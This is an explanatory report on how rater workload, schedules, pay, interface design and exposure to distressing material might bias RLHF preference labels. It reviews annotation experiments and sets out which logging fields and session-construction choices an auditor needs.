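# Auditing the working conditions behind RLHF preference data

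## How preference labels are made and what the datasets leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's choices between answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. After this stage, called pre-training, it continues text fluently and tends to reproduce whatever the documents contained, including harmful speech. Later, during RLHF, paid raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly.

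Raters are workers with hours, pay and supervisors, and some have to read upsetting material. If these conditions affect raters' choices, the effects end up in the training data. Auditing the conditions means collecting records of them, linking the records to raters' choices and testing whether the two are correlated.

### One comparison, from prompt to chatbot

Suppose a user writes that her father died in the spring and that she has hardly slept since, and asks what she should do. The developer has the current version of its model write two responses. Response A opens with condolences and discusses her loss for a paragraph before suggesting anything. Response B gives one sentence of sympathy, then five pieces of advice about sleep and a suggestion to see a doctor. The developer uses the model in training for both responses because, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement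 Learning from Human Feedback*, models have different writing habits, and comparisons of a model's own recent output train it more robustly than comparisons of another model's output.

A rater reads two responses, judges them using a rubric (the written instructions for judging), and marks a scale. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no middle, so raters could not declare a tie. HelpSteer3, a set of 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released, has scores from −3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on one of the models trained with it. If a rater marks response A as slightly better than response B, nearly all developers discard the "slightly" and record only that A was "chosen" and B was "rejected". This record is the preference label. It shows only that the rater judged A better than B, so A may still be bad advice.

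*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how developers then use the labels. They first train a reward model that can score any response, including ones no rater has seen. The chatbot then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the chatbot's starting point. The rater's choice about the grieving user therefore has a small influence on how the chatbot answers people in other kinds of trouble. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. An auditor can treat both routes alike at this stage because they start from the same labels.

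### The Bradley–Terry model and the assumption behind it

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical model, and the standard one dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 69% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

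When 31% of raters choose B over A, the usual assumption is that there is one stable probability of preferring A, that each label is a noisy sample of it, and that the noise averages out with enough labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this as a fair approximation when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clearly better answer meet these conditions, but judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support are much less likely to. In two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These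 effects are large, but they cover inconsistency from any source and do not isolate fatigue or strain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, relax the assumption by letting the score depend on the rater's state s as well as on the prompt and response. Each state then has its own Bradley–Terry probability, and the reward model fits the average over whatever states occurred while the raters worked. In the invented case, suppose that rested raters choose A 69% of the time, but that late in a long run of distressing prompts the condolence appeals to them more, the score difference rises from 0.8 to 1.4, and they choose A 80% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from that situation, A wins about 71% of comparisons in the full dataset. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same arrangements will estimate the 71% more precisely but will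 not recover the 69%.

A rater's state damages preference data when it recurs and pushes labels in the same direction each time. States that vary independently between raters and from hour to hour, around a stable average, add only ordinary noise.

### Conditions, states and traits

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give names to the links in this chain, and the names are easy to mix up.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
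|---|---|---|
| Annotation conditions | The external circumstances of the work | Ten-hour shifts with many prompts about death |
| Rater state | The rater's current internal condition under those circumstances, including mood, attention and composure | Worn down by hour nine |
| Rater state shift | A systematic change in that state, shaped by the conditions and wider pressures, and sustained over time | The same exhaustion on most days for two months |
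| Rater state confound | A recorded label that reflects the state instead of a stable judgment of quality | Choosing A where the same rater, rested, would choose B |
| Correlated rater state bias | Confounds that run together across raters | Colleagues on the same schedule leaning towards A in the same weeks |

Hard conditions may leave a rater's state unchanged, and an exhausted rater may still make the choices she would have made fresh. An auditor could therefore use interviews or surveys to establish that raters' states shifted, but would need the labels to establish that the shift confounded their choices. Confounds that all push in one direction bias the average even if every rater works alone, as in the 71% example. When they are also correlated within a group of raters, the labels contain less independent information than their number suggests, and any estimate of the bias becomes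 less certain.

Traits are a rater's lasting characteristics, such as beliefs, nationality or education, while states change over time. Research on who labels data has mostly concerned traits. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which messages they label as toxic. An auditor can find the effect of a trait by comparing two people, and the effect of a state by comparing the same person on Monday morning and Friday night. Auditors risk confusing the two because vendors (the companies that supply raters) often recruit in particular regions, so a gap between two vendors' labels could come from nationality, working hours, or both.

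No one has yet shown a rater state shift in the training data of a particular deployed model, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in a revised text dated 30 September 2026, do not claim to. They rely on evidence of psychological strain in related jobs, mainly content moderation and labelling harmful text, and argue that preference raters may share enough of the same vendors, schedules and material to make the hypothesis worth testing. It is still unknown how often comparable conditions occur in preference ranking, and whether they change the labels when they do.

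### What a row of data contains

A preference dataset is typically a table with one row per comparison. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the row holds the prompt, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater ID. It usually lacks the rater's workload, breaks, time on task, earlier exposure to disturbing material and access to support. Task-routing logs, which an auditor could use to see what other assignments the rater received, are often missing too.

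A choice made in the first hour of a shift and one made in the ninth can produce rows that differ only in the timestamp. If a dataset has timestamps but no rater IDs, an auditor can see that choices drift over the day but cannot tell whether individual raters changed or a different group came on shift. With both fields, the auditor can reconstruct when each rater was active, but only on the tasks in that dataset. A rater who spent the morning labelling violent content for another client will appear to have started work at noon.

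The datasets leave out some of the comparisons raters made, as well as some fields. Developers commonly buy labels in weekly batches, and Lambert expects them to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. Ghafouri and colleagues write that current practice filters out or gives less weight to comparisons on which raters disagree heavily. Both practices are sensible for training, but they leave auditors with a selected sample of the work. The selection may also depend on the working conditions being audited. If tired raters disagree more, for example, filtering out disagreement removes some of the evidence of their fatigue.

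Published statistics supply little of what the datasets leave out. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figures for agreement between raters. Such figures would help measure random error, but they are a poor test for a shared bias, because raters who are biased in the same direction agree with one another. Lambert notes that rubrics normally stay inside the laboratory that commissioned them and that vendors' default contract terms often forbid publishing the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

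### Where people still supply the labels

An audit of working conditions applies to labels that people made, but models now make many preference labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model reads the two responses and picks one. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI, where a model chooses between responses using written principles. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does. The reward model can then learn from the new labels as before.

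Price explains much of the shift from human to model labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated $1.30 per human comparison and one to two cents per synthetic one, then trained three small open models on the data that equal budgets would buy. On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat every human source at each budget up to $1,000. Human comparisons overtook the best synthetic result only when the team spent $13,000 on them, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, they never caught up. A language model scored the results and could have favoured text that other language models helped produce, although it agreed with two human checkers, both members of the team, about as often as they agreed with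 each other.

As far as outsiders can tell, developers with more money still use human raters. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories, the companies with the most capable models, treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that the balance of human and model labels in the latest systems is unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about how they do it. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have less noise and more bias. A sustained rater state shift would be an exception, because it would bias the human labels.

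Some research favours having people label the difficult comparisons and models label the rest. If "difficult" means that the two responses are close in quality, people would label the cases where their state could matter most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a state that adds 0.6 to the score difference in favour of one response raises the probability of choosing it from 50% to 65% when the pair is evenly matched, but only from 95% to 97% when that response is already strongly favoured.

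Reports on open models show more clearly who labels what. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Qwen model scored about 6.2 million responses from one to five on each of four aspects, and the preference pairs came from that pool. That scoring involved no work shifts or breaks to audit. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a judge model on HelpSteer3, votes from Arena (a public website where visitors compare chatbots) and synthetic safety data, then used the judge in RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that data and a judge trained in the same framework, and the earlier Nemotron-Cascade also drew on HelpSteer3. At least three models therefore depend on the same body of paid human labels, and a shift in those labels could affect all of them. The Arena votes fall outside the audit because no vendor sets the visitors' hours, though the visitors' moods may also affect their votes.

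Even a preference label produced by a model may be affected by human raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the new preference comparisons. If GPT-4o had picked up a bias from its own raters, its ratings could pass that bias on to a model those raters never encountered. An auditor would then need the work schedules of the people who labelled data for GPT-4o, which Tülu's files would not contain.

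## Evidence that working conditions change judgments

An auditor who asks a vendor for hundreds of details about raters' working conditions may get none of them, so it makes sense to ask first about the conditions that researchers have found to change what people choose. There are good experiments on people labelling tweets and checking figures, and a few long records of labelling work, but researchers have hardly begun to vary the conditions under which people compare chatbot answers.

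### Ten weeks of labelling tweets in Setswana

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a small project in South Africa in which three students labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The project kept the timestamp of every label. The students were native speakers of Setswana and received the university's standard hourly rate. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of 500 between 14 March and 24 May, each at their own pace and without seeing the others' labels.

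The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for the 20% agreement expected if raters picked among the five labels at random. The formula is κ = (P − 0.2) / 0.8, where P is the share of rater pairs that agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last, which means P fell from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the drop came between batches four and five, when kappa went from 0.82 to 0.64. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual convention but does not show the decline.

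Harder tweets do not seem to explain the change in agreement, which barely varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently a language-identification program recognised it as Setswana. Speed does not seem to explain it either. The raters went from about 20 seconds per label during practice to under nine by batch six, but they sped up most between batches one and two, when agreement held steady. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. This null result matters to auditors because seconds per item are easy to log and easy to mistake for a measure of care.

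The raters' runs of identical labels also grew longer. The average run rose from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during practice to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, steadily for two raters and less clearly for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but runs also lengthen when one label becomes more common. If tweets arrived in random order with the label shares of the finished dataset (15% positive, 42% negative, 43% neutral), even a fully attentive rater's average run would be about 1.6, and it would be longer in a batch with fewer positive tweets. An auditor who uses run length should compare it with the length expected from each batch's mix of labels.

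The result in the paper's title concerns the time between the first and the last rater's label on the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that raters who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

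There are at least two other explanations. One is that the gaps grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. The tweets with long gaps therefore came mostly from late batches, when the practice session was weeks old and end-of-term work was piling up. The analysis treats gap and batch separately, so it cannot show which of them matters.

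The other possible explanation is coordination. For a quarter of the dataset, three students labeled the same tweet within a minute of one another. At nine to twenty seconds a tweet, they must have been only a few tweets apart. The software hid their labels from one another, but they may have been talking, although the paper does not report that they did. Energy and mood would presumably drift apart over hours, whereas agreement dropped sharply between the first group and the second and then stayed level up to a full day. This is only a hint of coordination, because the middle groups are small.

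Even at face value, the study shows only that raters agreed less over time, since agreement figures don't detect bias that raters share. Detecting a shared bias would require knowing which labels became more common, and the paper contradicts itself on this. In one place, confusion between negative and neutral grows in the late batches, and in another it stays stable while confusion rises across all labels. The study is a good reason to record timestamps, batches and the date of the last calibration session, but it is weak evidence that fatigue changes preferences because it used three students and a sentiment task. Abdulmumin and colleagues also mention NaijaSenti, an earlier dataset in which agreement fell across batches in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but its builders did not investigate why.

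### Screen layout and position in the queue

Experiments can separate causes that are confounded in the record of a single project. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to say whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs and, under each design, collected three labels for each of the same 3,000 tweets.

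| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

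Raters were randomly assigned to designs and labeled the same tweets, so the design itself very probably changed the labels, by up to seven percentage points. The team had seen a similar effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), which gave 20 tweets to 1,007 raters. According to Kern and colleagues, those raters found hate speech in 46.6% of cases when the hate speech question came first and in 39.3% when it came second.

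The differences carried over into models. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from each design and tested them on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the two classes, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Classifiers did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned a separate standard from each design.

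The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to fatigue. Raters in those groups went through the whole batch twice, and they applied each label more often on the first pass (59.0% against 54.4% for offensive language, and 33.5% against 31.8% for hate speech). Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness might lower the quality of the second pass. But by then the raters had also read every tweet once, and familiarity could make an insult seem milder.

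*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same data to test whether a tweet's place in the batch affected its labels. Based on 44,550 labels from 908 raters, it estimated that raters were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive language. The effects were statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of design and label. The data stop at the fiftieth tweet, but if the pattern is real and continues, the judgments of a rater who labels several hundred items a day could drift considerably.

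The estimate is less certain because the team shuffled the tweets once and then showed each batch in the same order to all 15 of its raters. If the worst tweets happened to land near the front, every rater would seem to grow more lenient. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this and say they cannot identify the cause.

The problem also affects the published standard errors, which are the size that 44,550 independent labels would give, even though the 15 labels on each tweet resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for identical ones. If we assume a correlation of 0.4, the true standard errors would be about 2.6 times the published ones. The slope for hate speech would then be compatible with zero, and the slope for offensive language would be only just significant at the usual threshold.

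Tiredness is one of several mechanisms that could produce a real order effect. In their teaching slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list two others: a judgment can move towards the previous item (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Because of contrast, a mildly rude tweet may look harmless after an extremely rude one. They advise giving each rater a different random order, which would let an analyst separate the effect of an item from the effect of its position. They also advise logging the time per item and any revisions.

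Similar changes occur in preference work. A developer may change which response appears on the left, add a tie option, or start asking about helpfulness and safety on one screen. If a new shift pattern starts in the same month, the labels may change for reasons unrelated to the shifts. An auditor therefore needs the interface version and item order for every label, even though neither is a hardship for the rater.

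### Extra effort, bonuses and deadlines

Raters also respond to how much work each answer takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but they had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly varied several features of the task.

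Half the raters had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to reject it. Those with the extra step rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. That difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for other factors. Quality control based on accuracy alone would have missed the change in the mix of labels.

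The same thing could happen in preference ranking. If an interface demands a written reason whenever a rater marks a response as "much better" or flags it as harmful, tired or hurried raters might use those options less. This is an extrapolation from a different task, but the developer can easily check it because they know which options trigger extra work.

In the same experiment, offering a bonus did not meaningfully change any of the performance measures. Half the raters were told that the most accurate 10% would earn £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Raters may also have been trying already and found the task too hard, since they caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

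Beck and colleagues describe earlier research on pay as mixed. Some studies found that paying for performance increased engagement and others found no effect, while higher fixed pay did not reliably improve labels. These studies are mostly experiments with online crowdworkers, so they are weak evidence about full-time raters who rely on the job to pay their rent. Low pay might affect those raters' labels through longer hours, a second job or fear of losing the contract, and an experiment with a one-off bonus of 75 pence doesn't test any of these effects. The null results are a reason to doubt that a pay rise alone would change labels, but they don't justify leaving pay out of the records.

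The evidence on time pressure is even thinner. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on a computer's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. The nearest equivalent in preference ranking might be a tendency to favour whichever response the rater reads first, but that is a guess.

Results conflict on how the time raters choose to take relates to their judgments. In the emissions task, total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower raters were more accurate and rejected more figures. Together with the Setswana result, this suggests using time per item as one variable in an analysis and never as a score for the rater.

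### Mood and tiredness in other kinds of judgment

None of these experiments measured how raters felt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the longer raters work with disturbing content, the more they will prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally. They base this partly on the psychological theory of feelings as information, according to which people treat their current feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging. An upset rater might then take the comfort she gets from a warm answer as a sign that the answer is good.

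The best-known demonstration of the theory has not held up well. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported in 1983 that people interviewed by telephone on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on rainy days, unless the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. Thirty years later, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless analyzed survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. The prediction about raters could still be right, because weather affects mood much less than eight hours of reading about abuse does, but an auditor should not assume the effect exists.

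The idea that self-control runs down with use has also held up poorly. In 2016, 23 laboratories with about 2,100 participants tried to reproduce the effect using the same procedure and found an average effect close to zero.

Studies of doctors and teachers match raters' work more closely, because both groups also make many similar decisions in a row. In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found that American primary-care clinicians had about 26% higher odds of prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. Zhihan Wang, Jiaxin Pei and Jun Li analysed some 30 million grading records from a university's online system, which lists students alphabetically by default, and found that students whose work came up later received slightly lower marks.

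Such patterns are hard to interpret when cases do not arrive in random order, an objection critics have also raised against the famous study of parole judges. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025) handled this problem better than most studies by using a telephone advice service where scheduling made the allocation of calls close to random. It also registered its hypotheses before the main analysis. The data favoured no effect of fatigue on the nurses' judgments. The audit should therefore test whether hours into the shift affect judgments, without assuming that they do.

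*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that assigns work according to raters' mood and fatigue, but the raters are simulated. The researchers programmed fatigue to rise after set numbers of labels. The results may help someone design a scheduling system, but simulations cannot show how fatigue affects real people's judgments.

### What preference data itself can tell

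No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied raters' hours, pay or exposure while they ranked chatbot answers. There is some evidence on how stable such judgments are when nobody deliberately changes the conditions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. For its dataset, 87 people compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. These ten preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

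Ordinary noise would produce this result even if the raters' states did not shift. Suppose a rater has a fixed 80% chance of choosing response A every time she sees a pair. The chance that two of her choices match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, even if her mood and hours stay the same. With only ten raters and 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could also be well above or below 68%. An auditor would need to show that choices change more, or in a particular direction, when conditions change between the two occasions.

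Ratings of single responses are also unstable. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In a fifth of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think people often have no real opinion about such content and produce a number because the task requires one.

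Their analysis of PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so temporary states could still explain some of it. The inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings on average. They could really be more lenient, but part of the difference might be arithmetic, because when consistent raters score near the top of a scale, random variation has more room to lower ratings than to raise them.

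People who label hate speech also disagree with their own earlier labels. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* had raters repeat the task after a delay, in English and German. They agreed with themselves significantly less than dataset builders implicitly assume. The researchers had expected even lower agreement when raters worked in different languages, but did not find it.

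The one check on pace in pairwise data comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which experts compared outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied, and also scored outputs against detailed rubrics. Comparisons recovered the intended quality differences better than rubric scoring did, and took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for rubric scoring. The advantage was similar whether the experts had worked quickly or slowly. But the experts set their own pace, so the result doesn't show what would happen under a quota. The gap between the two methods could also stay the same even if haste made both of them worse.

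An auditor can sensibly start by asking a vendor for what the labelling software already logs: rater IDs, timestamps, item order and interface version. These fields cover the conditions whose effects have the best experimental support, and an auditor also needs them to study the more speculative ones. The auditor should ask about exposure to disturbing material soon after, despite the weak evidence, because its predicted effect is on answers to people in distress, which experiments with tweets and emissions tables would not have detected.

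| Condition | Best evidence | Direction of effect | Measured in preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen layout and question order | Random assignment of 917 raters (Kern and colleagues) | Label shares move by up to seven points, depending on the design | No |
| Extra work attached to one answer | Random assignment of 2,784 raters (Beck and colleagues) | Raters give that answer less often | No |
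| Position in a batch | 908 raters, with the same item order for everyone in a batch (Beck and colleagues) | Slightly fewer hate speech and offensive language labels later on | No |
| Weeks into a project, and gaps between raters | Logs of three raters (Abdulmumin and colleagues) | Agreement falls; no clear lean towards any label | No |
| Pay | One randomised bonus, plus mixed earlier studies (Beck and colleagues) | No consistent effect | No |
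| Self-chosen pace | Labelling logs and a comparison of faster and slower judgments (*JudgmentBench*) | No consistent effect | Only as a side check |
| Imposed time pressure | One experiment with AI suggestions | More reliance on the initial suggestion | No |
| Hours into a shift | Field studies of clinicians and nurses | Mixed, including a large null result | No |
| Mood and distress | General psychology, with failed replications | Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict a preference for validating answers | No |

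## Recording workload, pace and schedules

For each label, an auditor wants to know how long the rater had been at work, how fast she was going and what limits she was under. Labelling software records little of this directly, so the auditor has to work it out from the recorded times, making choices that can change the result.

### The fields to ask for

Some datasets already include timestamps and rater IDs. The auditor has to request the rest of these fields from the vendor or from whoever runs the labelling platform, the software in which raters read and submit comparisons.

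| Field | What it is for | Likely holder | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous rater ID (a code in place of a name) | Following one person from label to label | Platform operator | One person may get a new code after changing vendors |
| Item ID | Matching the same comparison across raters | Platform operator | An edited prompt may keep its old ID |
| Time assigned | Finding tasks that a rater received but never submitted | Platform operator | Raters may hold several tasks at once |
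| Time opened | Start of the time on task | Platform operator | The rater may open a task and walk away |
| Time submitted | Order of the labels and end of the time on task | Platform operator | Delayed uploads can give many labels the same time |
| Local time zone | Telling night work from day work | Vendor | It may be the office's zone and not the rater's |
| Idle time | Removing absences from the time on task | Platform operator or a separate tracking program | Reading without touching the mouse looks like absence |
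| Breaks | Timing and length of rest | Vendor's attendance system | An empty task queue looks like a break |
| Time limit | Pressure on each task | Developer or vendor, in the project settings | The settings may show only the latest limit |
| Output target | Pressure over a whole shift | Vendor's team leaders | Spoken targets never reach the software |
| Hours worked in the last day and week | Accumulated workload | Vendor's payroll, or the auditor's own calculation | Unpaid waiting and other jobs are missing |

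One company may hold only half of these records. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Kenyan data worker, identified as Grace, who worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Nairobi. She worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems, including its camera glasses. Sama tracked her attendance with a program called Zoho, while Meta's system recorded her breaks and daily productivity. Grace said everything except time tracking ran on Meta's software, so an auditor who asked only Sama would probably have learned when she was in the building but not how fast she worked. The article does not mention preference ranking.

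Grace's shift is also a good test of the time fields. Recorded in California time, it would run from noon to 8 p.m. and look like ordinary day work. A daily total that restarts at midnight would show five hours at 5 a.m., when she had been working for seven. Totaling the hours worked in the 24 hours before each label avoids that error but includes the last hour of the previous night's shift, so the auditor needs a separate variable for the time since the shift began. Grace also recalled that Meta cleared all the task queues around midnight on the day a Swedish newspaper published an exposé about the glasses. The hours after that would look like a long rest in a file of submissions.

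Some schedules are tied to the client's time zone. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, citing Business Insider, describes an AI training project at Uber that required contractors to do 70% or more of their work during the Pacific time zone's business day, from nine to five. Under a similar rule, a rater in Nairobi would work mostly between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m. in summer.

Platforms can record far more than these fields. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional raters made 4,200 preference judgments on conversations from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset. The software logged every click, scroll, pause and mouse movement without adding to the raters' work. But giving these logs to language models used to imitate individual raters often made the imitations worse. An audit has a different purpose, but this result is a reason to start with opening, submission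 and idle times, especially since mouse logs also mean closer surveillance of raters.

### From timestamps to sessions

To test whether choices drift during a stretch of work, the auditor has to decide where each stretch begins. The simplest method sorts one rater's labels by submission time and starts a new session whenever the gap exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose a rater submits five labels in a morning:

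| Submitted | Minutes since previous submission | Position with a 30-minute limit | Position with a 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 9:02 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9:05 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9:50 | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| 9:52 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The 30-minute limit gives two sessions, and the last label is the second in its session, submitted two minutes after the first. The 60-minute limit gives one session, and the same label is the fifth, submitted 52 minutes after the first. Over a full dataset, the choice of limit could move thousands of labels from the "fresh" end of the analysis to the "tired" end.

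Opening times can again change how the labels are grouped into sessions if the rule measures each gap from one submission to the next opening. If the rater opened the fourth task at 9:46, she was away from the platform's tasks for 41 minutes, and the 30-minute limit still splits the morning. If she opened it at 9:12, the gap was only seven minutes, and all five labels belong to one session.

Published studies differ widely in how long a gap they allow between tasks in the same work session, measured from submitting one task to accepting the next. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, studied logs from 2,676 workers on a marketplace for small online tasks. When they grouped only tasks that overlapped, about 3.5 million tasks formed 2,560,066 clusters, averaging 1.4 tasks each. Allowing gaps of up to a minute reduced that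 to 635,198 clusters of about 5.5 tasks. They chose one minute because longer limits merged few additional clusters. *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020) used 12 minutes on the grounds that employers normally have to pay for breaks.

Both are reasonable choices for calculating wages, but neither is based on how long a rater needs to recover her attention. Without evidence on recovery time, an auditor should choose one main limit before looking at the labels, repeat the analysis with shorter and longer limits, and report whether the result changes. The auditor should also keep the raw times so that others can draw the boundaries differently.

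### Why the gap between submissions is not reading time

On the invented morning, 45 minutes pass between the third and fourth submissions. The rater may have spent them reading a difficult pair, eating lunch, waiting for a task or working for another client. Even the two-minute gaps may include time spent loading a page or reading a message from a team leader. This method records no time for the first label of the day because there is no earlier submission.

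Measuring from assignment to submission can overstate working time, because people reserve tasks before they start them. Hara and colleagues found that 61.1% of workers had held two or more tasks at once. Suppose a rater accepts three comparisons at 9:00, spends four minutes on each and submits them at 9:04, 9:08 and 9:12. Measured from assignment, the comparisons took four, eight and twelve minutes, a total of 24 minutes for 12 minutes of work. The rater also appears to be slowing down, even though she spent the same time on each comparison.

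The time from opening a task to submitting it is a better measure, provided the auditor can remove time the rater spent away. He and colleagues dropped idle pauses of more than 30 seconds and got an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgment. This rule could also delete time a rater spent reading without moving the mouse. *Breaking Even This Week*, a newsletter that follows complaints on Reddit, reports that a worker lost six hours' pay because a tracking program picked up too little keyboard activity during a task that was mostly reading. This is a second-hand account of one dispute, but the same error could easily occur in preference ranking, where raters read a lot and type little.

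Timers that workers control can overstate working time. Handshake, a company that recruits people for AI training projects, tells its workers that an unpaused timer keeps running after they close the browser tab. They can correct the total before submitting, and a task may stretch over several days. Some projects run on the AI laboratory's own platform, where workers report hours through a tracking program or an online form. An auditor should therefore ask for the original start and stop times as well as the edited total.

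Even accurate times are of little use for comparing pace across different tasks. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for an ordinary comparison of two responses, more than seven times the figure from He and colleagues. Its raters had to read long responses to deliberately difficult questions. The researchers dropped extreme times to reduce the influence of breaks, but this may also have removed some of the hardest comparisons. A rater's pace is informative only when compared with the pace on similar items, preferably that rater's own usual pace.

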